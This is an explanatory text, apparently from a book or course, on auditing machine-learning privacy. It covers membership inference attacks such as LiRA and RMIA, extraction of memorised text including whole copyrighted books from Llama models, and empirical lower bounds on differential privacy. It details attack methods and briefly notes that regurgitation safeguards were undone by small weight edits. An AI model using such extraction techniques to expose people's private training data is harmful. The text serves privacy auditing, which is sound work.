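Here N(φ; μ, σ²) is the height of the Gaussian curve at φ. Suppose the hospital's model assigns probability 0.98 to the correct answer for Anna's scan, so φ_obs is about 3.9. If the IN models average 4 and the OUT models average 1, both with a standard deviation of 1, then Λ is about 65, meaning the observed value is about 65 times as likely if the model trained on her scan as if it didn't. Boris's scan is easier, and the IN models average 4 on it while the OUT models average 3.8. The hospital's model also assigns 0.98 to the correct answer for his scan, so a single loss threshold would treat the two patients identically.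 But his Λ is about 1, so the attacker learns almost nothing about whether the model trained on his scan.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test has a higher detection rate than a likelihood ratio test at the same rate of false alarms. LiRA only approximates that ideal test, because it reduces the whole model to one number per record and assumes those numbers follow Gaussian distributions.

The attack takes a lot of computation. Carlini and colleagues used 256 reference models for CIFAR-10, which take about 26 hours to train at six minutes per model. The same 256 models can be used to test every record if each record is in half of the training sets. Carlini and colleagues also describe an offline version that uses only OUT models, which the attacker can train before knowing whose record to test. The attacker then estimates how often a model trained without the record would be as confident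 as the target model. For Anna's record, this is about 0.2% of the time.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Carlini and colleagues argue that average accuracy is the wrong measure of privacy, and they compare two attacks to show why. Suppose each attack is tested on 20,000 people, half of whom were in the training data. Attack A is always right about 20 people, whom the attacker can pick out in advance, and guesses at random for the other 19,980. It gets about 10,010 answers right, or 50.05%. Attack B has a 50.05% chance of being right about each person. Both attacks are barely more accurate on average than guessing, but only attack A reveals with certainty whether particular people were in the training data.

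"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" recommends setting an attack's threshold so that the false positive rate is very low, such as 0.1%, and reporting the true positive rate at that threshold. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attack wrongly labels as members, and the true positive rate is the share of members it correctly identifies. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the simple loss attack found 0.0% of members, Shokri and colleagues' method found 0.3%, and LiRA found 8.4%. Their average accuracies were much closer together, at 59.4%, 59.6% and 63.8%.

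A low false positive rate matters most when few of the tested records are members of the training set. With 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, LiRA's true positive rate of 8.4% and false positive rate of 0.1% would correctly flag 840 members and wrongly flag 10 non-members. If only 1,000 of 100,000 records were members, the same rates would correctly flag 84 members and wrongly flag 99 non-members. The true positive rate alone is therefore not enough to judge how likely a flagged record is to be a member.

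### Getting by with fewer reference models

Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, developed a cheaper attack called RMIA (robust membership inference attack). It compares Anna's record with many other records z from the same population:

LR(x, z) = [Pr(x|θ) / Pr(x)] ÷ [Pr(z|θ) / Pr(z)]

Pr(x|θ) is the probability that the target model θ gives to the correct answer for record x, and Pr(x) is its average over the reference models. If the target model gives 0.98 for Anna and the reference models average 0.85, her ratio is about 1.15. The attacker calculates the same ratio for, say, 1,000 other patients. Anna's score is the share of these patients for whom LR(x, z), her ratio divided by the other patient's, is at least γ, which the attacker sets to 1 or slightly more. With γ = 1, answering "in" for scores of at least 0.99 should give a false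 positive rate of about 1%.

The comparison with other patients compensates for having few reference models. Zarifzadeh and colleagues measured each attack's AUC, the probability that it gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance. With one reference model on CIFAR-10, RMIA reached 0.686 and offline LiRA 0.532. With 254 models, RMIA reached 0.723 and the full version of LiRA 0.720, and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, LiRA was slightly ahead.

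Some of RMIA's advantage may depend on how the experimenters ran LiRA. Zarifzadeh and colleagues used the LiRA developers' code and got an AUC of 0.552 from offline LiRA with 127 models, while Carlini and colleagues had reported 0.674 with 128. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026) still describes LiRA as the main benchmark for new attacks.

A builder can also get a rough warning of a model's vulnerability without running an attack. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's success closely follows the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss. But this ratio is an average, so it does not identify the people most at risk. In Carlini and colleagues' experiments, models trained on CIFAR-10 were easier to attack at low false positive rates than models trained on ImageNet, a larger image collection,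 even though the CIFAR-10 models did much better on new images.

### Benchmarks that tested for dates

Large language models learn from so much text that training even one reference model can be too expensive. Many researchers therefore used attacks that don't require training one. These attacks score a passage by the model's average loss on the passage's tokens (words or parts of words) or by some variation on that loss.

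Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested five such attacks on the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters. Their training data, the Pile, is public and has a separate test set, so the researchers knew which passages the models had been trained on. Across the whole Pile, the best attack on the largest model had an AUC of 0.558. No attack exceeded 0.6 on any type of text except code from GitHub.

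Duan and colleagues give two main reasons for the attacks' poor performance. The models go through a huge dataset only about once, which leaves little trace of any one passage, and "non-member" passages share much of their text with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in non-member Wikipedia passages also occurred somewhere in the training data, and for GitHub the figure was 76.9%. The researchers also found that changing a few tokens in a member passage led the attacks to classify it as a non-member with high confidence. This is the wrong result for privacy, because a model that learned Anna's diagnosis from a slightly different sentence can still reveal it.

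Other researchers had reported AUCs of up to 0.88, but on test sets they put together after the models' release. WikiMIA, for example, takes its members from Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023, so an attack can do well on it by detecting which text is old.

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed how serious the problem was with "blind" attacks that never query the model. Simply checking whether a WikiMIA passage mentions a date from 2023 or later found 52.3% of members at a 5% false positive rate, and a classifier that counts words found 94.7%. Blind attacks beat the best published result on all eight test sets that Das and colleagues examined, including these five:

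| Test set | False positive rate | Members found by best published attack | Members found without using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| LAION-MI (captioned images) | 1% | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| arXiv papers, all earlier months against one later month | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv papers, one month against the next | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |

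Careful matching did not fully solve the problem. Among papers from consecutive months, those from March 2023 were still about 25 times as likely as the others to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting term from a conference with a deadline that month. In *SoK*, a review of the field, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) found that books matched by original publication date were still easy to separate because Project Gutenberg had changed the standard text at the start and end of its files.

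Meeus and colleagues counted at least ten new attacks that researchers had evaluated on such data. On a random split of the Pile, four older attacks and five of the newer ones did no better than chance against a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. Removing overlapping passages from a random split can make members and non-members differ again. Among medical papers, strict removal raised the word-counting classifier's AUC for telling members from non-members from 0.48 to 0.78.

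### Strong attacks at scale

These results left open whether language models reveal little about membership or the attacks were too weak. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) addressed this question by training more than 4,000 reference models on random subsets of C4, a public collection of web text. The models had 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The training sets held up to 50 million examples, while earlier studies of strong attacks on language models had used fewer than 100,000. The team used LiRA, with 128 reference models for each target, because it worked better than RMIA in this setting.

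LiRA clearly beat chance but was weak. For models trained in the usual way, with a single pass over an amount of data suited to their size, its AUC never reached 0.7. It was 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest model, which had about 1 billion. When every model trained on the same amount of data, however, the larger ones were easier to attack.

Repeating the training data made a greater difference. Training a model with 44 million parameters twice on half of the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Over ten passes, the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters rose from 0.573 to 0.797. Results from web-scale training are therefore no reassurance about a model trained many times on a small set of patient notes.

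Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 examples that LiRA rated most likely to be in one model's training set. Of these, 713 were members, while random guessing would have found about 500. Many individual results depended on chance events in training, such as the order of the data, and could change if the model were retrained. None of the 713 passages could be extracted with any meaningful probability, so the attack measured something different from verbatim reproduction.

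Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what attacks that use less compute could achieve in this setting. A different kind of attack might do better, because LiRA uses its reference data only to calibrate its test, which Haghifam and colleagues identified as a limitation of current methods. The models that Hayes and colleagues used are also small by current standards, and training 128 copies of a leading model to audit it is not realistic.

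### Can such a test prove that a record was used?

Copyright owners have sued AI companies over training data, and some researchers have proposed membership inference as evidence. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference cannot convincingly prove that a large commercial model was trained on particular data.

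Suppose a newspaper shows a judge that a model has an unusually low loss on one of its articles. The judge needs to know how often the same test would accuse a developer who had not used the article. This false positive rate is a probability over models trained without the article:

FPR = Pr[the test answers "in" for article x | the model trained on everything except x]

To estimate it, the newspaper would have to train such models repeatedly. It doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact training method, and even if it did, the training would cost too much. Zhang and colleagues examine and reject three ways around this problem.

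One way to estimate the test's false positive rate is to run it on articles that the model cannot have seen, such as those published after its training ended. These articles differ from the disputed article x in date and topic. The estimate also measures how often the test wrongly flags other articles, rather than how often it would flag x for models trained without x. Suppose half of all models trained without x would have a loss of 0 on it, and the loss on every other unseen article is always 1. A test that answers "in" for losses below 0.5 would never be wrong on the other articles, but it would falsely accuse half of the developers who did not train on x.

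The newspaper could instead compare articles from just before and just after the training cutoff. This reduces the difference in dates, but it covers only a short period, and the developer may have collected the newspaper's articles long before the official cutoff.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the remaining proposal, comparing a published text with unpublished drafts, to *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024). But published texts influence other texts that a model may be trained on. Even if J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have called him "Leo Osborne", a model trained on Wikipedia but not on her books would assign a higher probability to sentences about Harry Potter than to the same sentences about Leo Osborne.

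Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that these attacks often misidentify a record as part of the training data when it closely resembles one that was. An accused developer could demonstrate such errors in court to discredit an auditor.

The researcher Ivan Habernal similarly said in an October 2026 talk that membership inference can provide evidence that a book was in the training data, but not definitive proof, especially when researchers know little about that data (RC Trust, *When language models remember too much*).

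This argument is convincing for outsiders who test large models, but it depends on their lack of access. An auditor who has the hospital's data and training code can train small models without Anna's scan and measure the false positive rate directly. Even more simply, a cooperative builder can search the training data for the record. The auditor then has to establish that the builder supplied the complete dataset.

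### Tests planned before training

Zhang and colleagues' own remedy is a canary, a record that someone plants so that they can later test whether a model reveals it. A newspaper could draw a random nine-digit number and hide it in the code of a web page. Later, it would compare the model's loss on that number with its loss on other nine-digit numbers. If the model never trained on the page, the real number is no more likely than any other to have the lowest loss. With a set X of equally likely canaries,

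FPR ≤ k / |X|

where the test answers "in" if the real canary is among the k with the lowest loss. If it ranks first among 1,000 candidates, the false positive rate is at most 0.1%, and nobody has to train another model.

The guarantee requires a truly random choice and a canary that nobody quotes or copies elsewhere. The test doesn't require the builder's consent, but the builder has to provide some way to measure the model's loss on chosen text, which a chatbot that returns only its answers does not offer. If the builder's software strips hidden text from web pages, the test will probably miss the newspaper's articles, but this will not lead to a false accusation. A canary that appears only once in training may also have too little effect on the model to detect.

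Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. In the first, a publisher watermarks its text by using a secret random key to favour certain words, then checks whether the model's output favours the same words. The researchers report that this can work when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark, but few publishers supply that much of a large language model's training data. In the second, someone extracts a long passage of the original text from the model.

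Builders can make stronger tests possible by preparing before training. Meeus and colleagues recommend that builders set aside a random part of the data and record the split, as the developers of Pythia and several other open models did. This adds no training runs and gives auditors members and non-members that differ only by chance. Auditors can then measure how well an attack works on that model in general, but the result doesn't prove anything about one disputed record. Builders can also let an auditor insert random sequences into the training data. The auditor can then check how many the model reveals and, with a suitable design, convert the attack's error rates into a lower bound on ε.

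A canary can also be easier to detect in a model that is updated regularly, if the auditor has the versions from just before and just after it was inserted. *Sequential Membership Inference Attacks* (Michel, Basu and Kaufmann, 2026) studies an auditor who chooses both the canary and the update in which to insert it. In the simplest case, the "model" is the average of all records received so far. After ten updates of 1,000 records each, the canary is one of 10,000 records in the final average. But an auditor who has the averages from just before and just after the insertion can calculate the average of that batch alone, where the canary is one record in 1,000. Michel and colleagues found a similar advantage for models trained by gradient descent, with and without differential privacy. The auditor needs the builder's permission to insert data and has to save each version of the model before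 the next one replaces it.

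## Testing whether training data can be extracted

A membership inference attack on Anna works only if the attacker already has her record. Extraction is worse for her because it can reveal text the attacker has never seen. Suppose the hospital also trains a language model on its doctors' notes to help them write new ones. An extraction test measures whether someone could get the model to reproduce notes it was trained on.

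### Memorisation, extraction and regurgitation

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay written for lawyers, define three terms that people often confuse:

- Memorisation: it is possible to reconstruct from the model, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial part of a specific piece of training data.
- Extraction: a user sets out to get such a copy by prompting the model, and succeeds.
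- Regurgitation: the model outputs such a copy, whether or not the user wanted one. For example, a doctor might ask for a draft note and receive a paragraph from Anna's file.

A model memorises text in its weights during training, and extraction and regurgitation happen later, when it generates output. A long copy in the output is evidence that the weights hold the text, but they may also hold text that nobody has managed to extract. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare such a model to Google Books, which stores scans of whole books but shows only snippets and permanently withholds one page in ten. Courts disagree about whether weights that have memorised a text legally contain a copy of it. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, contrast a German ruling that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics with an English ruling that the image generator Stable Diffusion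 was not itself an infringing copy.

These definitions cover only copies of training data. If the hospital's model output revealed to a stranger, in new wording, that Anna has diabetes, an extraction test would not count the disclosure.

### The standard test

Researchers call the usual test discoverable extraction. The tester:

1. Takes a passage from the training data and splits it into a prefix and a suffix, often 50 tokens each.
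2. Gives the model the prefix.
3. Lets the model continue by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.
4. Counts the passage as extracted if the continuation matches the suffix exactly.

The extraction rate is the share of tested passages that pass step 4, and developers often report it when they release a model. The test works better on models that continue a text than on chatbots, which tend to reply to it. It also makes extraction much easier than it would be for a stranger, who would not normally have the first 50 tokens of Anna's note.

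In other ways the test is too strict. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a suffix. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding picked a different one, and the rest of the output diverged from the original. The standard test would record this as a failure to extract.

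### Extraction as a probability

Most deployed models do not decode greedily. They draw each token at random, favouring the more probable ones, so the same prompt can produce different outputs. Hayes and colleagues therefore calculate the probability p that one such output reproduces the whole suffix:

p = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₅₀

Here q₁ is the probability of the correct first token of the suffix, q₂ is that of the correct second token given the first, and so on. The tester can compute p without generating any text, by running the model once over the full passage and multiplying the probabilities it gives to the correct suffix tokens. A high value of p is unusual, because even a probability of 90% for each of the 50 tokens gives only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

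The formula for repeated disclosures by an assistant applies here too: n tries produce the passage at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. To reach a chosen probability P of success, an attacker needs

n ≥ ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

In the example that greedy decoding missed, p was 16.2% when the model drew from its 40 most probable tokens at each step. Six tries would then have about a 65% chance of at least one success, and 17 tries would have a 95% chance. If p were 0.1%, a 95% chance would take about 3,000 tries. A single success can be enough for an attacker who wants a phone or card number, because they can check each candidate elsewhere. A company can make this harder by limiting the number of queries.

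Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 Enron emails from Pythia's training data. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the greedy rate was 1.3%, but 9.04% of the emails were extractable with enough tries. The greedy rate can also overstate what users are likely to see. If an email counts as extracted only when the chance of getting it is at least 50%, an attacker needs more than 17 tries per email for the extraction rate to match the greedy rate.

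The choice of test can change which of two models looks safer. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data. When Hayes and colleagues allowed both models the same number of tries, GPT-Neo had the higher rate.

### When a match is only a good guess

Some notes, like some scans, are easy to predict. Any competent model will continue "The patient denies chest pain and shortness of" with "breath". *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) gives the example of a model that completes "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe". The paper proposes putting the same suffix after other prefixes drawn at random from the training data. If the suffix is still very likely, it is probably just a common phrase.

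*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg et al., 2026) compares training passages with similar passages that the model cannot have seen. The scores of the unseen passages set the threshold above which the tester may call a training passage memorised. With 999 unseen passages and a target false positive rate of 1%, a training passage must score higher than the tenth-highest-scoring unseen passage.

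One test used OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, and 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before its training cutoff and 5,000 from after it. With 10-token suffixes, greedy decoding reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the false positive rate was 1.84%, so about 24% of the apparent extraction rate was not evidence of memorisation. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single match behind the 0.04% was text that was in the training data after all. Researchers tend not to accept outputs shorter than 50 tokens as evidence of extraction, according to Cooper, Lemley and colleagues in *How much more extraction risk do we find*.

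The comparison depends on how closely the two sets of passages match. If the later articles are harder to predict because of their dates, as in the flawed membership benchmarks, the true share of false positives is higher than 24%.

### Two hundred books

The largest differences appear when researchers test whole works instead of random passages. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with publicly downloadable weights on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. The sample combined 100 random books with 100 chosen to include popular works, obscure ones and works by authors who were suing Meta.

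For each book, they took a window of 100 tokens, calculated the probability p of the last 50 (the suffix) given the first 50, moved the window forward by 10 characters, and repeated this to the end. *The Great Gatsby* has about 27,000 such windows. They then calculated the book's coverage, which is the share of its characters that lie in at least one suffix with p above a chosen threshold. Their lowest threshold was 0.1%. The experiments took 394 days of GPU time in total.

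Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, was the main exception. At the 0.1% threshold, its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96.3%. The next table compares that book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, at three higher thresholds:

| Model | Book | p at least 1% | p at least 10% | p at least 50% |
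|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

All three models trained on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data doesn't determine how much of the book a model memorises. Model size doesn't fully explain the differences either, since Llama 1 65B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 70B. A separate study, *Memorization* (2025), found that extraction rates rise with a book's popularity, probably because popular books appear many times in the training data.

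A model that can reproduce most of a book in short pieces may still fail to produce the whole book in one run. Cooper and colleagues tested this by giving Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter* and letting it continue from its own output, using a method that searches for the most probable text. They had to supply the chapter headings, but the model produced nearly the entire 304-page book. The output scored 0.992 for similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

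Chance does not plausibly explain these results. When Cooper and colleagues ran the sliding-window test on a novel published after Llama 3.1 was trained, only the copyright notice and popular quotations exceeded the threshold. The most probable other passage was about 13 orders of magnitude below the threshold.

### Why an average says little about Anna

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3, but it had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984*. A low rate in a random sample therefore doesn't rule out near-complete memorisation of a particular book.

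The extraction rate also doesn't show how many patients are affected. If the rate is 0.1% across the hospital's million notes, about 1,000 notes are extractable, and they might belong to 1,000 different patients or to 20 with very long files. A random sample of 10,000 notes would have a 99% chance of leaving out any particular note of Anna's.

Some patients may be at much greater risk than average. Hayes and colleagues found that phone numbers that appeared more often in the training data were easier to extract. Doctors often copy paragraphs from one visit's note to the next, so a patient with a long illness might have the same text in the data dozens of times.

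To learn about Anna, the auditor has to test Anna's notes, which requires access to the notes and to the model's token probabilities. This takes much less computation than a strong membership inference attack, because it doesn't require training reference models. If her file has 20,000 characters, the sliding-window test needs about 2,000 runs of the model.

### Counting near copies

An exact-match test counts a missing comma as a failure to extract the passage. Allowing small differences is easy with greedy decoding, which produces only one output to compare with the original. It is much harder with probabilities, because the tester has to add up the probabilities of every acceptable variant. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens. The tester could instead generate many outputs and count the near copies,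 but reliably estimating a probability of 0.1% takes about 100,000 outputs.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, found a way to estimate this risk with much less computation. At each step, their algorithm extends each of the 20 most probable partial continuations with its 40 most probable next tokens, then keeps the 20 most probable results. At the end, it adds up the probabilities of the continuations it found within five edits of the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. This takes about as much computation as generating 20 outputs. The total can be too low but not too high, because the algorithm may drop some near copies along the way.

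Llama 1 13B assigned a probability of 14.3% to the exact suffix of one passage from *The Great Gatsby*. It assigned a slightly higher probability, 14.8%, to a version with one different punctuation mark. The near copies that the algorithm found had a combined probability of 71.6%, five times that of the exact text.

Cooper and colleagues then compared four ways of measuring extraction on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B:

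| Test | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy output matches | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability is at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The most inclusive test found about four times as many passages as the standard one but used roughly 20 times as much computation. Rates for passages from after the training cutoff stayed close to zero. The difference between tests can be larger for a single work. In Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* met the 0.1% threshold only when near copies counted. For 1,289 of them, the sampling method used would never have produced the exact suffix.

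For personal data, the number of edits is a crude measure of harm. If the output changes only the spacing around a dash, it still reveals Anna's diagnosis. Replacing "diabetes" with "asthma" may also count as a single edit, but it makes the output wrong about her. An auditor of medical notes would need to check separately whether the output preserves the sensitive details.

### Each number belongs to a procedure

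Understanding AI's report on an early version of the book study was headlined *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book*. That figure is close to the final result for the 50% threshold, but the final result for the same model and book at the 0.1% threshold is 96.3%.

The length of the prefix matters too. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. A tester who used only short prefixes would have missed most of what the model had memorised.

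Even the 0.1% threshold is far stricter than a test of memorisation needs to be. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* compared books in the training data with later books by the same authors, and set each threshold at the highest score of any passage in the later book (after removing quotations from older works). For Llama 3.1 70B, these thresholds ranged from 10^−27 to 10^−21. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was extractable word for word within 100,000 tries per passage, or 18.7% with near copies included. A 95% chance of extracting a passage with a probability of 10^−21 would take about 3 × 10^21 tries, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries per second.

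The researchers therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorised" only if it passes the comparison with unseen text and if a fixed procedure can almost certainly produce it within a realistic number of tries. If the hospital reports that "0.1% of notes are extractable", the figure means little unless the hospital also gives the prefix and suffix lengths, decoding method, threshold, number of tries and allowed edits.

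None of these figures measures how often a model regurgitates text in ordinary use, since few users type in 50 tokens of an existing document. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) compares prefixes from the training data with more ordinary prompts, including generic and specific requests. Cooper and Grimmelmann note that the companies hold most of the data on how people use their products. An auditor would therefore need the company's logs to measure regurgitation among real users.

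### What output filters conceal

The clinics use the model only through the hospital's app. Cooper and Grimmelmann describe three ways a developer can keep memorised text from reaching users. The system can reject or change a prompt before the model receives it, further training can teach the model to refuse certain requests, and a filter can check the output before the user sees it.

An output filter can greatly reduce regurgitation, but it does not change the weights. A failed extraction through the app is therefore weak evidence about the model, but an auditor with the weights can calculate p directly. Any training data memorized in the weights could leak if the hospital later publishes the model, someone steals it, or another team builds a new app around it without the filter.

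Filters that look only for exact copies miss near copies. Ippolito, Choquette and colleagues (2022) studied a filter that stops a model from repeating its training text word for word, and reached the conclusion in their title, *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*. The later results on near copies support it, since a filter that blocked only exact 50-token matches would have missed every near copy of the 1,606 *Gatsby* passages. A filter also needs a record of the text it blocks. To keep Anna's notes out of the app's answers, the hospital would have to store the notes, or an encoded form of them, alongside the model and protect that copy too.

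Training a model to refuse may not remove the text either. *Memorization* reports that researchers could undo the protections against regurgitation in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 by changing only a tiny fraction of the weights. *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) proposes a way to suppress memorised output without changing the pretrained model. This avoids retraining, but an auditor should expect the original weights to hold as much memorised text as before.

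Researchers have also extracted long passages of books from commercial AI products. According to the technology news site The Decoder, they warn that the results can't be used to compare products, because they tested only a few books and used a different set-up for each model. Extracting a passage shows that the model contains the text and that the product's safeguards did not prevent the model from outputting it.

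## Auditing a differential privacy guarantee

The hospital says it trained its model with ε = 1.26. If so, there is a limit to how well any membership inference attack on the model can work, and an attack that does better refutes the claim. Auditors use this limit to turn an attack's success into an empirical lower bound on ε, the smallest value consistent with that success. They compare it with the provable upper bound the hospital calculated. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, the proof, the code or the audit contains a mistake.

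### From attack success to a bound on ε

The auditor first makes a canary, such as a blank scan with a false diagnosis. They then train many models, half on a dataset D that contains the canary and half on D′, which is the same dataset without it. An attack examines each model and answers "in" or "out". Let S be the set of models for which it answers "in". Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the attack's true positive rate (TPR) and Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is its false positive rate (FPR), so the definition of differential privacy (DP) becomes

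TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

Solving for ε gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

The definition covers every set S, so this bound holds for every attack, and the auditor can use whichever attack works best. Applying the same steps to the "out" answers gives ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ) / FNR), where the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of models trained with the canary that the attack misses. The auditor reports the larger of the two bounds.

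### What 2,000 training runs can show

Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it. The attack answers "in" for 400 of the first group and 10 of the second. With δ close to zero, the estimate is

ln(0.400 / 0.010) = ln 40 ≈ 3.7

Some of that may be luck, especially since the FPR rests on only ten models. Auditors therefore usually apply the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives exact confidence limits for a proportion. With 97.5% confidence in each case, the TPR is at least 0.3695 and the FPR is at most 0.0183. The chance that either limit is wrong is at most 5%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that

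ε ≥ ln(0.3695 / 0.0183) ≈ 3.0

This result refutes the hospital's claim of ε = 1.26. It would have been consistent with a claim of ε = 8, but would not have confirmed it.

The number of models limits the bound an audit can report, even with a perfect attack. If the attack labels all 1,000 models trained with the canary as "in" and none of the others, the confidence limits are 0.9963 and 0.0037, and the lower bound on ε is about 5.6. An audit of this size would therefore report at most 5.6, even for a model with no privacy protection. Doubling the number of models raises this maximum by only about 0.7, so certifying ε ≥ 8 takes about 11,000 models of each kind and an attack that makes no mistakes.

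### Using what is known about the noise

The calculation above assumes nothing about how the training procedure works. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, got much more out of each observation by using the fact that DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise. In the simplest case, the attack's scores form one bell curve for models trained with the canary and another, equally wide, for models trained without it. The distance between the centres, measured in standard deviations, is called μ, and the auditor can bound it from the error rates at a single threshold:

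μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, and both rates are set at their upper confidence limits. A standard formula then converts μ into ε for a given δ.

In the example with 400 true and 10 false positives, μ is at least 1.76, which corresponds to ε ≥ 8.5 at δ = 0.00001. The same models and attack gave a bound of only 3.0 before, because ε depends on rare, very revealing outcomes in the tails of the two curves, which 2,000 models will hardly ever produce. An auditor who knows that the curves are Gaussian can calculate the tails without observing them. In one comparison by Nasr and colleagues, the Gaussian method came close to the provable ε with 1,000 observations, while the general method needed 100 million.

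This is valid only if the curves are Gaussian. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) give two counterexamples in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*. The Gaussian formula can fail when training draws random batches, and when the auditor sees only the final output of several noisy steps. Both conditions are common in practice. A bound calculated this way may still be a good estimate, but the stated 95% confidence no longer applies.

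### Auditing with a single training run

Training thousands of copies of a large model is out of the question. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to get a valid bound from one. Their auditor uses many canaries at once:

1. Make m canaries and flip a fair coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. Train the model once.
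3. Give each canary a score, such as the model's loss on it with the sign reversed.
4. Guess "in" for the canaries with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and make no guess about the rest.
5. Count the correct guesses.

Before training, the odds that a particular canary is in the data are 1 to 1. Under pure DP (δ = 0), seeing the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε, so a guess is correct with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1). For ε = 1.26 that is about 78%. Steinke and colleagues proved that the limit holds for each guess even when the auditor knows whether the other guesses were right. The number of correct guesses W among r guesses therefore satisfies

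Pr[W ≥ v] ≤ Pr[Binomial(r, e^ε/(e^ε + 1)) ≥ v]

For δ above zero, the right-hand side gains an extra term of at most 2mδ, and usually much less.

Suppose the auditor makes 100 guesses and gets 90 right. A procedure with ε = 1.26 would allow at most about 78 correct guesses on average, with less than a 1% chance of 90 or more. Under pure DP, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.6. If all 100 guesses were right, this lower bound would be about 3.5.

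Steinke and colleagues tried this on an image classifier trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set, using 5,000 canaries and an auditor who could see every training step. For provable ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 8, they obtained lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. At ε = 8, the canaries reduced the model's accuracy from 78% to 76%, so a builder could plausibly run the audit on a model they intend to use.

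The bounds were looser than those obtained from many training runs, and looser still for an auditor who saw only the final model. A few canaries produced too few guesses for a confident conclusion, but the model could not memorise all of them when there were many. Adding ordinary training examples weakened the audit further, which is a serious limitation for the hospital because its training set would consist almost entirely of ordinary scans.

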